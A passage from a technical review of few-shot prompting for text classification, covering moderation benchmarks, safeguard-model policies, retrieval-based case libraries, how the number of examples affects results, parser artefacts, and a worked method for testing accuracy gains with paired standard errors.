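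Examples changed the behaviour of Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 more than their F1 scores suggest. With examples, Gemma found about 22 harmful posts instead of 16, but its false alarms rose from about 22 to 48. GPT-5.6 found about 21 instead of 14, and its false alarms rose from about 31 to 56. A platform whose staff check every flagged post might prefer to use examples, while one that removes posts automatically probably wouldn't.

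### How rare violations lower precision

False alarms matter so much here because nearly all random posts are harmless. Suppose a model finds two thirds of harmful posts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 posts, of which 27 are harmful, it finds 18 and wrongly flags 19, so its precision is 0.49. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts, it raises 49 false alarms and its precision falls to 0.27.

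On a set where 346 of 1,000 posts are harmful, the same change would lower precision only from 0.95 to 0.88. A prompt can therefore look safe to use on a benchmark with many violations even if it would overwhelm moderators with false alarms on ordinary posts. The set of already moderated posts is even less informative, because flagging every post in it gives an F1 of 0.91, and all three models scored between 0.91 and 0.93 with either prompt.

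This also explains why detailed rules helped. With label descriptions alone, the models flagged far more random posts than the human annotators did. The detailed rules, which include exceptions, roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. For the best models, typical examples also improved on the label descriptions, though not on the full policy.

### Why similar examples caused over-flagging

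Majumdar and colleagues found that performance fell sharply when the examples were the moderated posts most similar to the one under review. The models then flagged too many posts, especially as "rude". But in political-text annotation, Mishra and colleagues got their largest gains from examples similar to the text being annotated.

The pools of examples probably explain much of this difference. On Bluesky, the search for similar examples covered only posts that the platform had moderated, while the safe examples came from organisational accounts. For a joke full of swearing, the prompt would therefore include ten similar posts labelled "rude" but no similar joke that moderators had allowed. The prompt also contained about 90 violations and only ten safe posts, although violations are rare among real posts. Majumdar and colleagues did not test a pool that included similar but harmless posts,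 so this explanation is an inference.

The benchmark's design may also have put examples at a disadvantage. The annotators worked from Bluesky's official label definitions, as did the models given the written policy. The examples were labeled with Bluesky's own moderation decisions, and the annotators disagreed with about one in six of these in a sample they checked. If Bluesky's moderators follow unwritten conventions, the examples may have taught the models those conventions, but following them would not have raised the models' scores.

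The differences in speed and cost are clearer. Gemma processed posts about 6.5 times more slowly with typical examples than with the full policy, because every query included the images from the examples. Using examples instead of the policy also made labelling the benchmark cost 2.7 times as much with Gemini and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6. The main experiments did not combine examples with the policy, so they can't show whether a few examples would improve a prompt that already contains the rules.

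ModerationBench also gives reason to doubt that moderation fine-tuning makes a model easier to adapt. On random posts, Llama Guard 4, a later version of the 2023 model, scored an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, a general-purpose model, scored 0.44 with that policy. Shieldstral, whose developers trained it to accept different policies, scored 0.13 because it flagged about a third of the random posts.

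### Examples as part of the policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, are meant to apply whatever policy the user puts in the prompt. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which OpenAI wrote with the online-safety organisation ROOST, recommends that a policy have four sections: instructions, definitions of terms, criteria for what is and isn't allowed, and four to six short examples. It advises using borderline examples, including both violations and permitted content.

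A sample policy on spam lists "Buy gold rings here!" as spam but permits "HeLLo CLICK here FAST", which looks like spam but promotes nothing in particular. Each example illustrates a separate rule. As in the BFRS codebook, the examples appear among the definitions.

Space limits the number of examples. According to the guide, the models can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early testing suggested that 400 to 600 tokens work best. For a longer policy with several categories, the guide suggests shortening each category's section to 300 to 600 tokens, with one or two examples each of violations and permitted content. This advice may not apply to other models. On Bluesky, general-purpose models improved with a policy of about 3,000 words.

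OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to classify each text correctly under several policies at once. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b did so for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from. Training a model to follow policies can thus help considerably, unlike Llama Guard 4's training on fixed categories.

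Both safeguard models also reached an F1 of 0.829 on the OpenAI dataset that Llama Guard's developers had used. OpenAI ran that test with its internal policies, so the score isn't comparable with those of Wu and colleagues. The advice to include boundary cases is plausible and agrees with the experiments on ambiguous examples, but neither OpenAI document compares a policy with and without its examples. OpenAI also notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform the safeguard models.

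### Moderating with a library of cases

Some systems keep past decisions in a searchable library and update it when the policy changes. Class-RAG, which Meta researchers built in 2024, is an early and now somewhat dated example. For each text, it retrieves the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones, each with a short explanation. Llama 3 8B, which the researchers fine-tuned to use such examples, then classifies the text. Ordinary in-context learning does not involve this fine-tuning.

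The researchers trained it on CoPro, a dataset of prompts for image generators, and tested it on two others, I2P++ and UD. The new texts differed more in their source than in their categories of harm. On I2P++, AUPRC was 0.229 with examples from the original dataset and 0.791 after the researchers added 1,691 examples from the two new sources to the library. They also report averages over the original texts and eight disguised versions, for instance with typing errors or extra spaces, which allow a comparison with a prompt that has no examples.

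| Examples in the prompt | I2P++ | UD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.303 | 0.932 |
| Four, from the original library | 0.235 | 0.914 |
| Four, from the enlarged library | 0.677 | 0.974 |

Suitable examples helped a great deal on I2P++, while examples from the old source were slightly worse than none. The prompt without examples may have been at a disadvantage because the model had always seen four examples during fine-tuning.

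The large gain on I2P++ could have come from the model learning to recognise the plain style of photo captions instead of the difference between safe and unsafe content. All of the dataset's unsafe texts come from one collection of image prompts, and all its safe texts come from a collection of photo captions. The new library examples came from the same two collections.

Chen and colleagues also reversed every label in the library and removed the explanations. The model changed its answer to "unsafe" for 99.5% of safe texts, but to "safe" for only 12.3% of unsafe ones. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training. So examples may work much better for making a policy stricter than for relaxing it.

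Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, tested a policy that became more lenient. They used 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women from the Chinese platform RedNotes, sorted into four levels of risk. The revised policy exempts some posts, including factual statements about one person. To give an invented example, "My ex never washed a dish" could become acceptable, while "Men never wash dishes" would not. The revision moved a category's boundary and so changed the labels of 10,000 posts, whereas the label swaps by Mishra and colleagues only exchanged the names of existing groups.

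The paper's own system, CaseLaw, decides without a language model. A trained model first summarises each post and extracts the phrases that suggest a risk. The system then finds the 16 most similar stored cases. Each case has its own similarity threshold and counts as a vote for its current label only if the new post meets that threshold. The table shows recall in percent, averaged over the four levels.

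| Method | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt with the policy | 49.8 | 46.1 |
| Prompt with retrieved examples, labels never updated | 64.9 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6 | 65.6 |
| Class-RAG | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| CaseLaw, labels updated | 83.9 | 82.8 |

Under the original policy, retrieved examples raised recall by 15 points over the zero-shot prompt. After the policy was revised, some of the examples' labels were outdated, and the gain shrank to about 8 points. The examples presumably still helped because four fifths of the labels had not changed. Both prompts were tested on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a recent model, so outdated examples can be a problem for recent models too.

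CaseLaw lost almost no recall, but it received much more information about the new policy than the zero-shot prompt, which contained only written rules. CaseLaw's library held 40,000 cases, and about 8,000 of them had new labels if the revision affected them in the same proportion as the whole dataset. A fairer test of in-context learning would put the relabelled cases in the language model's prompt. Class-RAG comes closest to this, since its library can also be edited, but its model had been fine-tuned as well. If its cases received the new labels too, the fine-tuned model may have kept applying the old policy, much as it tended not to label unsafe texts as safe in the reversed-label test.

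CaseLaw's performance depends on both the size and the composition of the library. Its macro-F1 was 64.0% with 1,000 cases and 83.8% with 40,000. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, macro-F1 fell to 69.3%, and recall for the worst-recognised label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. When near-duplicates filled three quarters of the library, macro-F1 fell to 69.5%.

This imbalance is worst for a newly invented category, because CaseLaw can't assign a label that no stored case has. If none of the retrieved cases is similar enough to vote, CaseLaw sends the post to a human reviewer. But a post from the new category may resemble older cases closely enough for them to vote, and CaseLaw then gives it an old label.

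## How the number of examples and the model change the effect

Most studies that vary the number of examples use familiar categories, such as news topics or types of software requirement, so they give only indirect evidence about new ones. Examples may help more when the category is unfamiliar. Most of the models below also date from 2024 or early 2025.

### From zero to eight examples

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) tested five models on AG News, a public dataset of news articles sorted into world, sports, business and science/technology. Every prompt, including the zero-shot one, named the four categories without defining them and told the model to answer with only the category name. The table gives macro-F1 on 200 articles for each number of examples.

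| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

The best number of examples ranged from zero to eight across the five models. GPT-4o-mini's score rose by 0.05 with eight examples. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest of the five without examples, but its score fell by 0.27 with two. Llama 3.1 8B improved a lot with one example but lost almost all of that gain with eight.

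The large changes are much more certain than the small ones. For each comparison, the researchers randomly shuffled the answers from the two prompts and counted how often a difference as large as the real one appeared. For the drop in Llama 3.3 70B, this happened less than once in 10,000 shuffles. For GPT-4o-mini's gain, it happened 12% of the time. That gain is also the best of five attempts, which makes it look stronger than it is. Dwivedi and Soni estimate that confirming a gain of 0.04 would take at least 700 articles.

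The study also used only one set of examples for each number, so we can't fully separate the effect of the number from that of the content. With one, two or three examples, at least one of the four categories has no example in the prompt, and a model may then favour the labels it has just seen. This could explain why Llama 3.3 70B partly recovered at five examples, which is enough to cover every category. The researchers propose instead that a few examples prompt the model to deliberate about them, and that more examples bring it back to short answers. They tested neither explanation and report scores per category only as averages over all six settings.

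Llama 4 Scout scored 0.695 with one example, 0.820 with two and 0.704 with three, which looks more like an effect of the particular examples than of their number. Llama 3.1 8B's performance collapsed with eight examples. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that the longer prompt overwhelmed the model, but eight news items take up only a small part of the 128,000 tokens it can read.

### How much the parser explains

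A parser is the program that turns a model's written answer into a label. If it can't find the label, the item counts as an error even when the model was right. Dwivedi and Soni's first parser failed on many of Llama 3.3 70B's answers because the model often wrote a sentence instead of a single category name, so they replaced the parser and rescored the answers.

| Demonstrations | Answers the first parser could not read | F1, first parser | F1, corrected parser |
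|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.796 | 0.907 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0.542 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0.366 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.304 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 0.256 | 0.785 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.513 | 0.781 |

With five demonstrations, the first parser made a loss of 0.12 look like 0.54. The corrected parser found a category in at least 98% of answers, so the researchers conclude that the remaining losses come from genuine misclassifications.

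This conclusion is too strong. The researchers cut off every answer after 20 tokens, and the corrected parser takes the first category word it finds. If an answer begins, "This article describes a business dispute between two football clubs, so the best category is", the parser records "Business" and the answer counts as readable but wrong, even though the model might have gone on to write "Sports". Still, long answers probably don't explain the whole drop, because the score was lowest with two demonstrations, while the first parser failed most often with five.

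The code printed in the paper adds to the doubt. As printed, the first parser accepts a category name anywhere in the answer, so it would have parsed the answer that the paper gives as an example of its failures. The two versions of the parser differ only in how they handle variants of one label, such as "Science & Technology", and that difference can't account for three quarters of the answers.

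Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini always gave a readable label, so better formatting can't explain their small gains. The researchers attribute Llama 3.1 8B's poor zero-shot score to answers that even the corrected parser couldn't parse. If that is right, its score rose by 0.34 with one example mostly because the model learned the answer format, and a user might get the same benefit by restricting the output to the four labels.

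### Up to 160 examples

Over-prompting means adding so many examples that performance falls. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by giving seven models up to 160 examples. The models classified software requirements as functional (what a program does) or non-functional (qualities such as security), or sorted them into finer classes. The zero-shot prompt described the task and listed the classes.

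The researchers built a pool of examples balanced across the classes and selected from it at random, by similarity of meaning, or by TF-IDF, which compares the words in two texts and gives rare words more weight. On the two-way task, TF-IDF worked best for every model except Llama 3.2 3B, which did better with random examples. The table shows what happened as the number of TF-IDF examples rose.

| Model | Two classes (PURE dataset) | Twelve classes (PROMISE dataset) |
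|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo | Peak at about 5 to 20, then a gradual decline | No significant drop |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-3-4B | Peak at about 5 to 20, then a gradual decline | Steep decline |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Decline from the start | Steep decline, worst beyond 80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Peak at about 5 to 20, then level | Still improving between 120 and 160 |
| Mistral-7B | Steady improvement | Weighted F1 steady, macro-F1 rises and then falls |

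The steepest declines were in small models, which were also the most vulnerable to misleading examples in earlier experiments. Llama 3.2 3B stopped doing the task properly. With two classes and more than 20 examples, it called every requirement functional or guessed, and with twelve classes it often assigned several classes to one requirement. Rare categories are worth checking because Mistral-7B's later decline on twelve classes showed up only in macro-F1, which weights all classes equally.

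With 10 to 20 selected examples, Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 of 0.95 on the two-way PROMISE task, while the best fine-tuned model in the comparison reached 0.94. But Tang and colleagues chose the number of examples using the same dataset, which may account for the 0.01 difference.

One part of the study comes closer to testing a redefined category. The original PROMISE labels follow the 2011 version of a software quality standard. When the researchers relabelled the data to fit the 2023 version, every model reached its best score with fewer examples, and GPT-4o's score rose from 0.76 to 0.905. According to Tang and colleagues, the new labels probably match what the models learned in training better than the old ones do.

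If so, examples are more useful when an institution's categories differ from those the model learned in training. But the relabelling also made the task easier by cutting the number of classes from twelve to nine and removing some ambiguous ones. The two GPT-4o scores also come from different ways of splitting the data.

No single limit on the number of examples fits all models and tasks. The SafeVision image moderator did best with only four text examples, while Tang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models with long context windows kept improving with hundreds of examples. The datasets in that study had many labels, so a prompt needed many examples just to show each label once. In the Bluesky experiments, 100 example posts did not seem to be too many for Gemini 3.5.

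### Word lists and worked examples

Examples in a prompt can be typical words or inputs with their answers. Wang, Figueredo and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation*. They asked Qwen2.5-32B whether a sentence in a radiology report compares the current scan with an earlier one. The instructions could include a list of words that suggest a comparison, such as "stable" or "increased". The prompt could also include demonstrations, such as "No larger pleural effusions" with the answer yes. The table gives F1 scores on 1,975 sentences.

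| Words in the list | Demonstrations | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.918 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.884 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.801 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.766 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.894 |

A list of eight words alone worked better than three demonstrations alone. The list acts as part of the definition, much like the lists of typical members in GoLLIE's guidelines. A list of four words worked worse than no list, perhaps because the model treated the four words as the complete list, but the researchers did not test why.

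Going from three to five examples lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 92.4%, or about 47 fewer correct sentences. The drop is unlikely to be only noise, but it may be due to the particular examples added. The study's main results also use the best-scoring combination on the same sentences, so its score may be somewhat too high.

In a related task, the model classified a condition as improved, worsened or unchanged. The number of demonstrations made almost no difference. F1 was 0.862 with none, 0.864 with two and 0.862 with four. Wang and colleagues infer that the model relied on what it had already learned, which seems reasonable for such an ordinary distinction.

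Adding examples can't fix errors that depend on information the model doesn't have. The best prompt for detecting comparisons left 103 errors, and 56% of them involved phrases that the human annotators had labelled inconsistently, because they had also read the patient's earlier reports. The model was given only one sentence.

### Worked solutions in mathematics

In mathematics, the examples in a prompt usually include the working as well as the answer. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these worked solutions still help stronger models. The tests used GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school word problems, and MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

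Researchers found that common scoring software for GSM8K ignored the model's boxed answer and took the last number in the text. If a model boxed the answer 18 and then added "so she fills all 3 crates", the software would take 3 as the answer. When the researchers scored the boxed number instead, zero-shot accuracy rose above few-shot accuracy. The few-shot examples had ended with phrases like "So the answer is 18", which made the model put its answer last, where the software would pick it up.

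The researchers confirmed this by gradually removing content from the demonstrations under the old scoring. Demonstrations still helped when "xxx" replaced each question and solution, as long as the closing phrase remained. When the researchers removed that phrase too, accuracy fell to the zero-shot level.

With the scoring corrected, eight demonstrations gave the stronger models about the same accuracy as none, or slightly less, however the researchers selected them. Weaker or older models, such as Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, still improved clearly. Demonstrations with solutions written by more capable models worked better than ordinary ones and occasionally beat the zero-shot prompt, for example when Qwen2.5-72B received six of these demonstrations on MATH. But replacing half the words in the demonstrations with "XXX" usually changed little, so Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong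 models mostly ignore their content.

The "strong" models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones probably need worked solutions even less. However, the finding may not apply to new categories. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas the right label for a post can depend on a convention that the model can't infer from the post or from its training.

### Reasoning models

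Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. *Few-Shot Prompting*, by tnn1t1s, quotes DeepSeek's paper on its January 2025 reasoning model, R1, as saying that "few-shot prompting consistently degrades performance". The quote doesn't specify a task or the size of the effect. Later experiments show that the claim is not true in general, even for DeepSeek's own models.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, had models predict students' grades, on a scale from 0 to 10, from facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress. Study time correlated most strongly with the real grades, at 0.73. Without examples, Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress the longer it reasoned, and its predictions got worse. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, the predictions followed study time more closely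 at every length of reasoning.

Examples lowered the error of every model in the study, including R1. They also mostly stopped longer reasoning from doing harm, although o3-mini still got worse. In their written reasoning, the models looked for the most similar students and based their estimates on those students' grades, much as a nearest-neighbour vote does.

In this task the models predict a number instead of a category, and the zero-shot prompt gave no information about these students' grades. The examples showed the usual range of grades as well as the role of study time, so part of the drop in error may come from guessing in the right range. The closer link between predictions and study time is better evidence than the lower error that the examples corrected the models' reasoning.

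*Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues, 2026) tested something more like a redefined category. The prompts told the model to add before multiplying, so that 3 + 2 × 4 equals 20 instead of 11. This rule is easy to state but contradicts what the models learned in training, as does a codebook that gives "protest" an unusual meaning.

The researchers compared ten randomly chosen demonstrations with ten chosen from the model's mistakes. To get the second set, they ran the model on simple practice expressions and added the ones it got wrong to the prompt, with the correct working. The table gives accuracy in percent on 200 expressions of each type.

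| Model | Simple: none | Simple: random | Simple: from mistakes | Nested: none | Nested: random | Nested: from mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.5 | 90.5 | 96.7 | 35.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 94.7 | 97.5 | 97.2 | 74.3 | 80.5 | 87.0 |
| deepseek-chat | 70.5 | 77.0 | 84.5 | 33.8 | 39.0 | 43.5 |
| deepseek-reasoner | 95.5 | 80.5 | 96.0 | 67.5 | 66.5 | 87.0 |

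Random examples lowered the accuracy of deepseek-reasoner, probably a version of R1, on two of the study's five sets of expressions, including the simple set, and raised it on the other three. Examples drawn from mistakes raised it on all five, though by only half a point on the simple set. The researchers ran this model only once per setting because of the cost, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

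The choice of examples therefore mattered more than whether the prompt had any. The wording of the prompt mattered too. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking became more accurate with examples that presented the steps line by line, but stayed the same or became less accurate when the steps were in a list. Fioravanti and colleagues report that accuracy levelled off at around ten examples and mostly fell beyond 50.

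The demonstrations helped the models follow the new rule even though every prompt stated it, which is encouraging for a team that redefines a familiar word. However, unlike a labelled post, which shows only the result, these demonstrations showed every step of the working. A short system prompt also contained some basic examples, apparently in every condition, so even the zero-shot prompts may have included some.

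Developers' advice for reasoning models does not rule out examples either. OpenAI's guide to its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which reason before they answer, recommends including a few boundary cases.

### How to test a gain fairly

Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, had a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort school mathematics tasks into four levels of cognitive demand, following a guide for teachers. The prompts with and without examples both defined the levels. Adding two examples per level raised the model's score from 7 to 8 out of 12. The score of Coteach, an education tool built on Anthropic's Claude, rose from 6 to 9.

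With only 12 tasks, these gains are weak evidence that the examples helped. With the examples, Gemini gained two correct answers and lost one, while Coteach gained three and lost none. But if each of Coteach's changes were a coin toss, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. Without examples, the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash turned three right answers wrong and three wrong answers right. The few-shot prompt also used a different file format, which may have affected the results.

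A better test still compares the two prompts item by item, but on many more items. Suppose n items go through both prompts. Some that were wrong become right (gained), and some that were right become wrong (lost). Then

difference in accuracy = (gained − lost) ÷ n

standard error = √(gained + lost − (gained − lost)² ÷ n) ÷ n

and the range from about two standard errors below the difference to two above it is a 95% interval.

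Cheng and colleagues published such counts for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, using a zero-shot prompt and a prompt with eight demonstrations. The model got 91 problems wrong with both prompts, 92 wrong only with the zero-shot prompt, and 91 wrong only with the demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore changed the outcome on 183 problems, but accuracy was almost the same, at 86.1% without them and 86.2% with them. By the formula, the difference is 0.1 points with a standard error of 1.0, so the true effect could be a gain or loss of up to about 2 points.

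For example, a team might have 400 labelled reports: 200 of riots, 160 of violent protests and 40 of drone killings, the new category. Both prompts contain the same definitions, and the few-shot prompt adds two demonstrations per category, none of them from the 400 reports.

The team first scores the answers with a strict parser, which accepts only the bare label. The zero-shot prompt gets 260 reports right and the few-shot prompt 318, a gain of 14.5 points. The team then lets the model finish its answers and uses a lenient parser, which also accepts a final answer at the end of a sentence. This raises the scores to 300 and 320 and reduces the gain to 5 points. The other 9.5 points came from format, and an instruction or a restricted output might produce the same improvement.

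The 5-point net gain comes from 48 reports gained and 28 lost. The standard error is √(76 − 1) ÷ 400, or 2.2 points, which gives an interval of roughly 1 to 9 points. Using the same reports for both prompts makes the test more sensitive. If the team had treated the two scores as coming from different reports, the standard error would have been 2.9 points and the interval would have included zero.

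The result so far applies to one set of demonstrations, so the team draws four more sets the same way and repeats the comparison with the lenient parser.

| Set | Gained | Lost | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in drone reports recognised (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 28 | +5.0 | +12 |
| B | 41 | 35 | +1.5 | +9 |
| C | 45 | 31 | +3.5 | +11 |
| D | 33 | 41 | −2.0 | +4 |
| E | 46 | 28 | +4.5 | +10 |

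The average gain is 2.5 points, half the gain from set A. With only five sets, the 95% interval for this average runs from about −1 to +6 points, so the team can't be sure that a typical set helps overall. The interval accounts for variation between sets but not for the additional uncertainty from sampling the reports.

The last column shows a clearer gain that isn't visible in the overall score. Every set of examples helped the model recognise drone killings, by an average of 23 percentage points, with an interval from about 13 to 33. The team should also check the new label's precision, since a model can recognise more drone killings just by using the label too freely.

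If the team wants to try several numbers of examples, it should use some of the reports to choose the best number and measure the gain on the rest. Otherwise it may pick a number that did well only by chance, as could have happened with eight examples for GPT-4o-mini. But splitting 40 drone reports leaves only 20 for each step, so a team with a new category may do better to choose one number in advance and look for more reports to test.
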